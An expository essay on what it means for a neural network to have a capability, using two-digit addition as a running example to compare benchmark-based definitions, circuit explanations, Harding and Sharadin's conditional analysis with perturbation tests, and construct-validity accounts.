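# What It Means for a Neural Network to Have a Capability, and What Circuit Explanations Add

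## What is claimed when a model is said to be able to do something

A capability of an AI model is something it can do, such as translating a letter or adding two numbers. Developers advertise capabilities, and regulators want to know about the dangerous ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, point out that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on standardised tests. Most claims about capabilities rest on such tests. Someone gives the model a set of questions, counts the right answers and concludes that it can or cannot do the task. This conclusion is harder to justify than it looks, because it depends on what it means to have a capability, and researchers disagree about that.

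Since about 2020, researchers have had a second kind of evidence. They can trace part of the calculation inside a model that leads to an answer, and alter it to see what happens. If they find the calculation, they have learned how the model does something, but it is less clear whether they have also learned that the model can do it.

Standard definitions of capability have changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for policymakers by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had much the same definition without the last three words. The added words tie a capability to conditions, so it is fair to ask what a model can do when those conditions change.

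Suppose someone types "What is 23 + 34?" into a language model, a program that continues text, and the model returns 57. Asking whether the model can add raises most of the difficulties in saying that a model can do something.

### From the question to 57

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very large arithmetic function. Its simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with nerve cells, are arranged in successive layers, and each connection between units has a strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes a rule for addition, so if the trained network adds correctly, it does so because of the values training gave its weights.

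The weights are the same for every question, but the activations, the numbers the network computes as it turns an input into an output, differ from one question to the next. For example, "23 + 34" and "23 + 35" produce different activations from the same weights.

Most current language models share a design, the transformer. The software cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words, numbers) and assigns each token a long list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to these lists. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a sum, which in simplified notation is

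$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial set of lists. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the contribution of layer $k$'s attention component, which moves information between positions in the text, for instance from "23" to the end of the question. $\text{MLP}_k$ is the contribution of the layer's multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons that transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, the software prints the token with the highest score, here 57. Because the state is a sum, a researcher can delete one term and see how the output changes, though the later terms also change because each layer takes the earlier layers' output as input.

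A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. Addition is a common example. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that a model's perceptron layers mainly approximate the size of the sum, while its attention layers mainly do modular addition, which keeps only a remainder. For 23 + 34, the remainder is 7 on division by 10 and 1 on division by 2. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. Deleting selected parts of the activations confirmed that the model uses them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model whose weights Meta has published. In layer 21, one neuron tracks the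 last digit of the sum and another tracks whether the sum is odd or even. A neuron in layer 28 tracks the tens digit.

A rough estimate and the last digit are enough to determine the answer. Numbers ending in 7 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than five, 57 is the only candidate.

### What a tester decides beforehand

A prompt is the input the model receives. The pair (23, 34) has to be written into a prompt, such as "What is 23 + 34?" or "Add thirty-four to twenty-three". These two prompts are for the same sum, but the network gets different tokens from each.

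A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, separates the phenomenon a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and metric used to measure it. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. In the running example, the phenomenon is adding two two-digit numbers. There are 8,100 such sums, from 10 + 10 to 99 + 99, and the task might be to answer 100 of them.

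Researchers operationalise a capability by choosing which questions count as tests and which answers count as success. The background conditions are everything around the model during the test, including the wording of the prompt and any tools, such as a calculator. Carro and colleagues also list the limit on how much text the model may produce and its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token.

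The choice of test problems matters even for arithmetic. Bean and colleagues use the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it handles awkward numbers.

### Two claims about the same model

Suppose a tester draws 100 of the 8,100 sums at random and uses one prompt throughout, and the model gets 98 right. The tester could make either of two claims.

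1. The model adds two two-digit numbers correctly in 98 of 100 cases.
2. The model adds two two-digit numbers correctly in 98 of 100 cases, and it does so by estimating the size of the sum in some components, computing the last digit in others and combining the results.

The first is a black-box capability claim, because its only evidence is the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who makes it has to defend these sums, scored by exact match, as a fair test of addition. The result must also hold up when someone repeats the test under the same background conditions. Finally, the 100 sums must be representative of the other 8,000. A random sample is only roughly representative, because 98 successes in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 93 to 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical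 tests to compare results.

The claim implies nothing more than this. It would be true of a network that had simply stored the answers to nearly all 8,100 sums, and of one that fails on every three-digit sum.

The second is a circuit-explained capability claim, and it carries all the commitments of the first and several more:

- The activations of the named components really do carry the size and the last digit of the sum.
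- Interventions have the predicted effects. With the last-digit components out of action, the answer to 23 + 34 should land near 57 and often end in the wrong digit. With the size components out of action, it should tend to end in 7 and miss by tens.
- The rest of the network contributes little to the result.
- The same components do the work across the range of sums. Barez and colleagues distinguish the search for a circuit behind a whole set of questions from the tracing of a single one, and a trace of 23 + 34 alone would not support a claim about the other 8,099.

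The longer claim can therefore be false while the shorter one is true. This is a real risk. Barez and colleagues report that accounts of internal mechanisms are often incomplete because researchers find one pathway that matters and miss others that do the same job.

In return, the longer claim might help determine whether a model lacks a capability, which tests do badly. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, note that a model may score low because it cannot do the task, because it did not pick up what the tester wanted, or because safety training suppresses the behaviour. Barez and colleagues conclude that tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and that verifying its absence requires examining the model's internals. Their warning about incompleteness weakens the second conclusion, because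 a search that misses one pathway out of three can lead to a false report of absence, just as a badly worded prompt can.

### Three things "independent" could mean

Asking whether "the model can add" states an independent fact about the model combines three questions that can have different answers. The division that follows is not standard in the literature.

**Independence from the test and the background conditions.** According to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a model's success depends heavily on the examples in the test and on how the user phrases the question. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 counted less accurately when the right answer was an improbable number, such as 83, than when it was a probable one, such as 100. But a change in score does not prove a change in capability. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from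 performance, what a person shows of that ability on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to models. A child may fail a test because she misunderstands the wording. Similarly, a model may be unable to reply in the required format and still assign the highest probability to the right answer. A single success or failure is therefore not enough to establish whether a model has a capability.

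Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, give this idea a formula. The score on question $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the ability itself, $s(x_i)$ the effect of the question's phrasing, $r(h)$ the effect of settings such as temperature, $g(c)$ the effect of context such as standing instructions, and $\epsilon_i$ random error. If a capability is independent of the test, it is $\theta$. Yet a tester observes only $\phi$. To separate ability from phrasing, Jo and Wilson have to assume that the effects of phrasing average out to zero over all the natural ways of putting a question; without some such assumption, no amount of data would tell the two apart. The formula thus presupposes an ability that stays put while conditions vary, and cannot serve as evidence for one.

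**Independence from other capabilities.** To return 57, the model must also process an English question and produce a number in a form that the scoring rule accepts. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the capabilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills, in three layers that build on one another, with perception, attention and memory at the bottom. It calls benchmark scores "descriptive but not diagnostic", because a wrong answer to a reasoning question may come from a failure of memory or attention. Fang and colleagues based the layers on research on human cognition and acknowledge that they have not validated the dependencies, so it is still a hypothesis that models' capabilities build on one another in this way. Benchmark designers treated their target as a composite of several abilities in 61.2 percent of the benchmarks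 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, and as a single whole in 36.5 percent.

**Independence from the internal mechanism.** Imagine two models that give identical answers to all 8,100 sums. One looks up each answer in a stored table, and the other combines an estimate of the sum's size with its last digit. Both can add if adding only means giving the right answers, but only the second can if it means calculating them. Real cases are less clear-cut, but Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which models that behaved alike relied on different computations, some of them on brittle shortcuts.

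These answers can lead to different conclusions about the same model. If a capability is steady success on a given test, whether a model has it depends on the test and not on the mechanism. Identifying the capability with a circuit roughly reverses this, because whether the model can add then depends only on the mechanism and not on how the prompt is worded.

### No agreed conception

In 2024 Anwar and colleagues found that the field had no well-established definition of a capability. Researchers mostly inferred that a model had a capability from its success at tasks that seemed to require it, and argued informally when results conflicted. For example, papers on whether models can reason about people's beliefs reached different conclusions because they tested different samples.

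Anwar and colleagues described three more exact ways to define a capability. The first is success over a domain, so a model can add integers, for example, if its outputs closely match the true sums. The second is an internal computation. By this definition, a model can add if any circuit in it can perform addition, even one that is never active, so a model that answers every sum wrongly might still be able to add. The third is a latent factor, a variable of the kind psychologists use, which explains why some models outscore others across many tests. Anwar and colleagues did not choose among the three, judging that nobody yet understood their strengths and weaknesses well. They urged researchers to state which definition they meant, so that readers would not mistake differences in definition for contradictory results.

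Later work has not settled the matter. Jo and Wilson write that the notion of capability behind a score is "rarely articulated or agreed upon". They describe five theories, ranging from a plain average of right answers to a network of interdependent skills, and hold that none is strictly better than the rest. In their experiments, the same benchmark results supported different conclusions under different theories. Definitions of particular capabilities are also disputed. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2 percent of benchmarks defined what they measured, and 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested.

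Papers from 2026 differ on what a claim about a capability requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) opposes the demand that a capability must exist as a real cause of test scores, and argues that talk of capabilities is justified by helping people describe, predict and evaluate what models do. Fang and colleagues also tie their domains to observable behaviour, and say they are not giving an account of models' internal architecture. Barez and colleagues hold that some questions about capabilities need evidence from inside the network. These positions have become more explicit since 2024 but have not moved closer together.

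Three views emerge from this dispute:

- A capability is reliable success on a range of questions under stated conditions.
- A capability is whatever stands in the right relations to other measurements.
- A capability is the internal process that produces the success.

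## The view that a capability is reliable success

People who test models usually assume, without saying so, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably. The assumption is hard to state exactly, because each simple version is wrong about some model, real or imagined. Philosophers and AI researchers have repaired it in several steps.

### Success over a domain

The simplest version compares two functions. Let $g$ be the function that defines the task, which for addition is $g(x, y) = x + y$. Let $f$ be the function the model computes, and $A$ a set of inputs. The model has the capability over $A$ if

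$$f|_A \approx g$$

which reads "$f$, restricted to $A$, approximates $g$". In the running example, $A$ is the set of 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The sign $\approx$ needs a threshold, and a tester might settle on correct answers for at least 98 percent of the pairs.

On this definition, anyone who claims that a model can add must specify which numbers it can add. A tester could try all 8,100 sums, but nobody can try every film review or every legal question, so a claim about the untested part of $A$ needs a further argument. The usual argument is that the tester drew the sample at random from $A$, but this doesn't help if users later ask a different mix of questions.

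Another difficulty is that a tester has to decide what $f$ includes before testing it. Somebody has to write the pair of numbers into a prompt, and software has to turn the network's scores into an answer. Either or both of these steps could count as part of $f$.

### Where the model ends

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin begin with this decision. The core of a language model is a function $p_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, that turns a list of tokens into scores. Outside this function, a tokenizer produces the tokens and an inference procedure picks the next token from the scores. Commercial products also add instructions placed before the user's first message, filters on inputs and outputs, search engines, and programs that run the code a model writes.

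Harding and Sharadin count only $p_\theta$ as the model and treat everything else as background conditions. They call this choice largely conventional. They count a feature as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in every test. Testers vary the prompt, the temperature and occasionally the tokenizer, so all of these are background conditions. When the surrounding software becomes very elaborate, Harding and Sharadin think it is better to speak of a new model.

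Whether a capability claim is true can depend on what counts as part of the system. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and stores its notes. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking, after which they played reasonably well. The claim "It can play Hanabi" is therefore true of the model with these additions but not of the model alone. The textbook compares this with the philosophical view that a notebook someone consults reliably is part of that person's memory.

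A model can also have a general ability but lack a more specific one. Suppose a content filter blocked every harmful output of some kind. Harding and Sharadin would say that the model still has the general ability to produce such outputs, but not the more specific ability to do so when deployed behind that filter. A regulator who asks what "the AI" can do could get either answer.

### Why one success is not enough

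A right answer to one question under one set of conditions does not show that a model has an ability. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws each token at random, with equal probability, from the whole vocabulary.

If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM answers "What is 23 + 34?" correctly once in 50,000 tries on average. The chance of at least one success within $k$ tries is

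$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^k$$

This is about 50 percent at $k = 35{,}000$ and about 95 percent at $k = 150{,}000$. If "can" meant "sometimes does", UNIFORM could add, and it could also translate Homer, since every finite text has some chance of appearing. Harding and Sharadin hold that very few claims of ability are true of UNIFORM, so they first require **reliability**. Other things being equal, the more reliably a model succeeds across a range of suitable queries, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. The threshold varies with the task. If a model produces hate speech even once, in any situation, that may be cause for concern.

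Researchers nevertheless measure success within $k$ tries, called pass@k, partly to study what training adds to a model. Its counterpart, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ tries succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compares the two on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change surface details but keep the logic. The Google researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

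If a model answers a question correctly in $c$ of six tries, the estimates for four tries are

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - \frac{\binom{6-c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}, \qquad \text{pass}^4 = \frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

With five right answers out of six, pass@4 is 100 percent and pass^4 is 33 percent, so a single lapse makes a large difference.

The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. Each family had four questions, and the models tried each question four times. The five best models got at least one of the sixteen tries right in every family, but on average they got all sixteen right in only 85.8 percent of families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got all sixteen right in 92.4 percent. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got at least one right in 98.8 percent of families and all sixteen right in 18.6 percent.

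Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail such tasks, it is usually because they use the capability inconsistently and rarely because they lack it. In support, they found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the other questions in the same family. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one question.

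This conclusion depends on a lenient standard, one success in sixteen tries. When the answer is a small number, someone guessing at random between one and ten would meet that standard about 81 percent of the time. The best model's errors were also mostly consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.9 percent when one success in four tries was enough and 97.5 percent when all four had to succeed, so it failed all four tries on most of the questions it ever missed. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few failed the other three. In the terms of the first definition, these failures are gaps in the domain $A$ that more tries do not fill.

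Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall, averaged across models, to questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half to variation between tries. "Reliable" thus covers both performing consistently on the same question and succeeding across a range of questions, and a model can do either without the other.

The scores also understate how reliable these models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Human reliability by the same standard is unknown. Raters answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly on a single attempt, but nobody tested whether they could get sixteen right in a row.

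### Failing in spite of the ability

Harding and Sharadin's second requirement is that an account of capabilities should separate **competence from performance**. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a dark room or when distracted, but he still has the ability.

For language models, the equivalent of bad light is often an unhelpful prompt. Scores rise when the prompt contains worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. Researchers also raised scores on one set of abstract puzzles by changing how the text was split into tokens. Kelly and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. With the same weights, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all sixteen tries right in 97.5 percent of the families on mathematics and step-by-step procedures at high effort, and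 in 55.1 percent at low effort.

The orthodox analysis, as Harding and Sharadin call it, is that a model is able to do X if and only if it reliably does X across the relevant queries under some set of background conditions. They adapt it from philosophical work on the word "can", and they think most machine learning researchers hold it without spelling it out. On this analysis, a poor score under one prompt doesn't show that a model is unable to do X, since it may do well under another. The analysis also explains why tests alone cannot establish an inability, since there is always another prompt to try.

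The analysis also applies to comparisons. HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, gives models identical prompts by design. Harding and Sharadin object that identical prompts, though they seem fair, can hinder one model more than another. If the question is which model is more capable, each should be tested under the conditions that suit it best. Comparisons with people raise the same problem because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

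But "some set of background conditions" is broad. If a calculator counts as a condition, every model that can call one can add. Harding and Sharadin could reply that a model with a calculator is a new model, though by their own rule this depends on whether testers always leave the calculator attached. A prompt can also contain the answer, and no convention about what counts as part of the model will solve that problem.

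### Succeeding without the ability

Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model returns 57, which is correct. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before asking the same question, and the model happens to return 57 again. Harding and Sharadin don't take either answer as evidence that the model can add. In the first case the model is repeating a number from the instruction, and in the second it is picking one at random, so both answers are correct only by coincidence.

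Their third requirement, **non-coincidence**, is that an account should explain why such successes are no evidence of the ability and offer a way to detect them. Greater reliability does not solve the problem. Kevin could score perfectly by memorising the label of every vase in the test, or by sorting the vases by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

In 2019 McCoy and colleagues found a real case of this in BERT, a language model that did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Three simple syntactic rules of thumb could largely explain its scores. One was to accept a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, so that "the lawyer thanked the judge" would follow from "the judge thanked the lawyer". The standard tests contained too few such sentences to expose BERT's reliance on these rules, and its performance fell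 when the researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers.

Memorised test items are the other common cause. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, which may include published tests and their answers. According to a 2023 study of causal reasoning cited by Harding and Sharadin, GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of cause-and-effect pairs. Research problems bring a similar risk. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model had found published papers that the keeper of the problem list did not know about. Finding them was useful, but it showed an ability to search the literature rather than to solve the problems.

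For Harding and Sharadin, a shortcut is a coincidence in this sense only if there is some possible case in which it and the real ability give different answers. If Kevin's rule of thumb were right about every vase, they would say that he can detect forgeries by using it. By the same reasoning, they would have to say that a model with all 8,100 sums in a stored table can add two-digit numbers. They also allow for abilities tied to a setting. Kevin could detect forgeries for an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has already seen, even though he could not judge a new one.

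### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin add a condition to the orthodox analysis to rule out coincidences. They hold that a model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries, the model succeeds at X if its output is best explained by its being directed at X.

The idea goes back at least to the early twentieth-century philosopher G. E. Moore. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for their clause about explanation, and say their account doesn't depend on whether the word really fits. Calling a model's output directed at addition means that "it is adding" predicts what the model would do in altered circumstances better than rivals such as "it is repeating the number in the instruction".

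They turn this into a perturbation test with two parts, both of which the output must pass:

- **Sensitivity.** The output changes when the tester changes something that matters to X.
- **Insensitivity.** The output stays the same when the tester changes something that does not matter to X.

For addition, the numbers matter and the wording does not. A model that follows instructions should behave roughly as follows.

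| Prompt | Answer | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| With the order to output 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 | No, fails sensitivity |
| With the order to output a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | Probably another number from 50 to 60 | Probably another number from 50 to 60 | No, fails insensitivity |

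A tester can check the rival explanation in the same way. If the model is repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number to 61 should change the answer to 61, and replacing "output" with "say" should not affect the answer.

An output can pass the test and still be wrong. A model that answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, however the question is worded, counts as trying and failing, and such failures are evidence against the ability. For the sensitivity part of the test, the tester has to choose changes that alter the right answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 alters both numbers, but a model that adds should still return 57.

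Harding and Sharadin build an evaluation protocol on this test:

1. Operationalise X and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions and run every query under each.
3. Use a test fixed in advance, such as the perturbation test, to decide which outputs were attempts at X, and discard the others.
4. Conclude that the model can do X if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain. Otherwise conclude that it cannot.

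Suppose a model is given 100 sums, declines to answer 40 and gets 59 of the other 60 right. A plain test scores it at 59 percent, while the protocol scores it at 98 percent because it leaves out the 40 refusals, which don't measure how well the model adds.

Kelly and colleagues made the opposite choice and counted refusals as failures, on the grounds that a model should not refuse harmless questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6 percent of tries, but because the test requires sixteen straight successes, one refusal is enough to fail. Counting refusals therefore lowered its score from 67.4 to 63.0 percent of families. Testers should drop refusals if they want to know what the model can do, and count them if they have to rely on it. Harding and Sharadin recognise that reliability matters too, and suggest reporting how often a model tries alongside how well it does.

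### Proofs that pass a checker

None of this requires looking inside the model, and for some capabilities there seems to be no need to. In 2024 Harding and Sharadin listed mathematical discovery among the abilities that may never have a good benchmark, because a benchmark fixes in advance what counts as success. Proof checkers can avoid this problem, since nobody has to know the proof beforehand. The best known, Lean, is a program that tests every step of a formally written proof against the rules of logic and either accepts or rejects the proof.

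On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to find an approximation even slightly better than a standard method gives. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a Lean certificate and that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet.

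Chance and memorisation, which explained the earlier successes, cannot explain this one. UNIFORM would produce a given text of 1,000 tokens about once in $10^{4699}$ tries, and valid proofs, though numerous, are a minute share of all possible texts. The model could not have memorised a proof, because the problem was open. Experts were working on closely related questions, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Related work may have supplied ideas, but mathematicians also build proofs from such ideas.

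Theorem proving also has no counterpart to BERT's rules of thumb. A model can judge correctly that a conclusion follows without having worked it out, since the answer is only yes or no. But any process that produces a valid proof has proved the theorem, whatever else it did. People could therefore be sure that the system was able to prove the conjecture even though nobody knew which parts of the network had produced the proof.

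I think that is as strong as the case for doing without mechanisms gets, and it covers less than it may seem to.

One checked proof shows that a system could prove one theorem, but the claim that it "can solve open problems" covers a range of problems, so it depends on how reliably the system solves them. When OpenAI announced ten other solved problems earlier in 2026, its researcher Noam Brown added that the company had tried other major problems without success (his remark is reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Calculating a success rate requires counting the failures as well as the solved problems. OpenAI did measure a success rate on a different problem. After verifying a proof described in its *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, it tested how often its models succeeded on that problem with different amounts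 of computing power.

Adding a checker also changes which system has the ability. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 100 tries, which makes it unreliable on its own. If it gets up to 500 tries and a checker identifies any valid proof, the combined system is reliable, because it delivers a valid proof with a probability of 99.3 percent.

UNIFORM plus a checker would return 57 within 150,000 tries about 95 percent of the time, so the pair could be said to add, but the checker does the adding because it has to determine that 23 + 34 is 57. Blind search for a long proof would never finish, so most of the credit for finding one must go to the model. The argument from checked proofs therefore works for long outputs that someone can verify and nobody could find by chance, but not for an answer as short as 57, which has too many other possible explanations.

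### A model that never tries

The conditional analysis has a familiar logical weakness, because a statement of the form "if P, then Q" has no counterexample when P is never true. The test for trying was meant to exclude lucky guesses. UNIFORM only guesses, and its answer changes when the wording changes, so it practically always fails the insensitivity part of the test and almost never counts as trying to add. Since it then has almost no failed attempts, the analysis, read literally, implies that UNIFORM can add and do nearly everything else.

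Harding and Sharadin discuss the problem using a different hypothetical case, in which developers train a model so thoroughly against hate speech that it never tries to produce any, whatever the prompt. Most people would say the training had removed the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

They have three replies. One is that, in their protocol, fewer remaining attempts after discarding give weaker evidence. Three successes in three attempts, for example, are consistent with a true success rate as low as 29 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and if no attempts remain, there is no evidence. This is sound advice on what a tester can conclude about an ability, but it doesn't change the definition.

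They also doubt that the conditional has a definite truth value in such a case, because their notion of trying is so thin. This seems right for UNIFORM, since any model that tried to add would be a different model, and so there is no fact about what UNIFORM would answer if it were trying to add.

Finally, they offer an amendment, borrowed from work by Mandelkern and colleagues on human abilities. Under this amendment, a model can do X if there is an action practically available to it that would typically lead it to do X if it tried. They suggest measuring availability by the total probability of the outputs that count as the action. For UNIFORM, the answer 57 has a probability of 1 in 50,000, so adding is barely available to it. Hate speech is likewise barely available to the perfectly trained model.

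The amendment gives the right verdicts, but it makes having an ability depend partly on how likely the model is to act, and the conditional clause was supposed to keep those two things apart. It also needs a threshold for how available an action must be. A model that refuses 999 requests in 1,000 and writes working malware for the other one has the action available to a small degree, and the analysis does not determine whether that is enough. In practice, a tester would look for a prompt that makes refusals rarer, which brings back the endless search of the orthodox analysis.

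Discarding outputs can also hide real failures. In 8 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and so missed a detail that the researchers had changed. Because such an answer does not respond to a change that matters, the model was not trying to solve the puzzle it was given, by the perturbation test, and the protocol would discard the answer. But overlooking the changed detail looks very much like an inability to solve the puzzle.

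A simpler repair would require that, under some conditions, the model both tries and succeeds on most queries. UNIFORM and the puzzle-solver would then rightly fail, and the "output 57" case would still not count as adding. A model that refuses under every possible prompt would lack the ability, which matches the common judgement about the perfectly trained model.

### Capabilities that behaviour cannot tell apart

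Harding and Sharadin concede that their perturbation test cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all background conditions. Their example is "genuine" understanding of language versus sensitivity to which words occur together. If the two always led to the same outputs, no prompts could show which one a model had.

For some capabilities, a tester cannot run the half of the test that checks whether the model ignores irrelevant changes. In translation, almost any change to the sentence changes what the model should produce, so there may be no irrelevant changes to try. It can also be unclear how far a tester must reword a question before memorisation stops being a plausible explanation for a correct answer.

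Harding and Sharadin accept that no amount of behaviour can rule out all but one explanation. When testing people, testers can rely on shared assumptions about how human minds work, but they have no such assumptions about models. For this reason, Harding and Sharadin present the perturbation test as one way of applying their definition, and allow that deciding what best explains an output may require intervening on the model's internal representations. They also let testers define success partly by internal states from the start, for instance by requiring that the model represent a particular property of the input.

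These concessions matter more for some questions than for others. A shopkeeper who wants correct totals doesn't need to care if the till's model recalls stored two-digit sums. Someone who wants to know whether the model calculates can try longer numbers, which a table of two-digit sums would not cover. But failure on those would not show whether the model calculates or recalls 23 + 34, because a method of calculation can also have a limited range.

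## The view that a capability is defined by its relations to other measurements

A tester can also test the model's other skills. If the model also subtracts and solves word problems, "it can add" looks like a better description than "it remembers sums". On the second view of capabilities, these connections provide extra evidence and also give the word "add" its meaning when people apply it to a model.

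The view comes from psychology. Psychologists cannot observe a person's reasoning ability directly, as they can height, so they treat it as a construct, a property they infer from test scores. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to. Theorists disagree about what that requires. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben compares three accounts of construct validity and asks which one suits language models.

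### Three accounts of construct validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a version of this view in 1955. For them, a construct is a position in a nomological network, which is a set of constructs and observable variables connected by testable laws or correlations. "Reasoning" gets its meaning from its expected links to things such as working memory and success on logic puzzles. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores show the links the network predicts.

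Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted the focus from the construct to how people use a score. They asked whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from the score. For example, a score of 98 percent on two-digit sums may justify letting a model total restaurant bills but not letting it audit a bank. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a score as part of its validity.

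In 2004 Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this standard a thermometer is valid because temperature exists and changes in it move the mercury. A test of addition would be valid only if models had a real ability to add, and differences in that ability caused differences in their scores.

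### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben thinks Borsboom's account is too demanding for language models. Human reasoning is at least plausibly connected to biological mechanisms, but he argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, beyond giving the kinds of answers people associate with it. Anyone who infers a real attribute from behaviour needs especially strong evidence.

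A defender of the causal account could offer circuits as that evidence and identify a capability with the components that produce the behaviour. Freiesleben replies that the findings are fragmentary and concern narrow matters, such as a place (Paris), an object (the Golden Gate Bridge) or an operation (addition). He would want robust mappings between internal structures and the behaviour associated with complex capabilities such as reasoning. He objects only to the current evidence, so new circuits could overturn his objection. Nor does the objection settle the running example, addition, which is one of the cases where he grants that researchers have found mechanisms.

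A defender of the causal account could also stop talking about measuring models' capabilities altogether, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive because such talk is useful. Another option is to identify a capability with the behaviour itself. But success on one set of questions does not cause success on another, even if the two are correlated. This version of the causal account therefore offers only a pattern of associations, which Cronbach and Meehl's account already provided.

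Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane explain how to justify a conclusion from a reasoning score but not what reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them. Some theorists therefore treat the three accounts as complementary. The network defines the construct, Messick and Kane's questions govern its use, and the causal account applies where someone can identify causes.

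To build a network for reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It has narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. A model's reasoning score is a weighted average of its scores on the tasks below. The tester then checks the links:

- Two independently built tests of the same task should agree.
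- Reasoning scores should correlate with scores for related capabilities, such as working memory (convergent validity).
- They should not correlate with scores for capabilities the theory treats as separate, such as emotional intelligence (discriminant validity).

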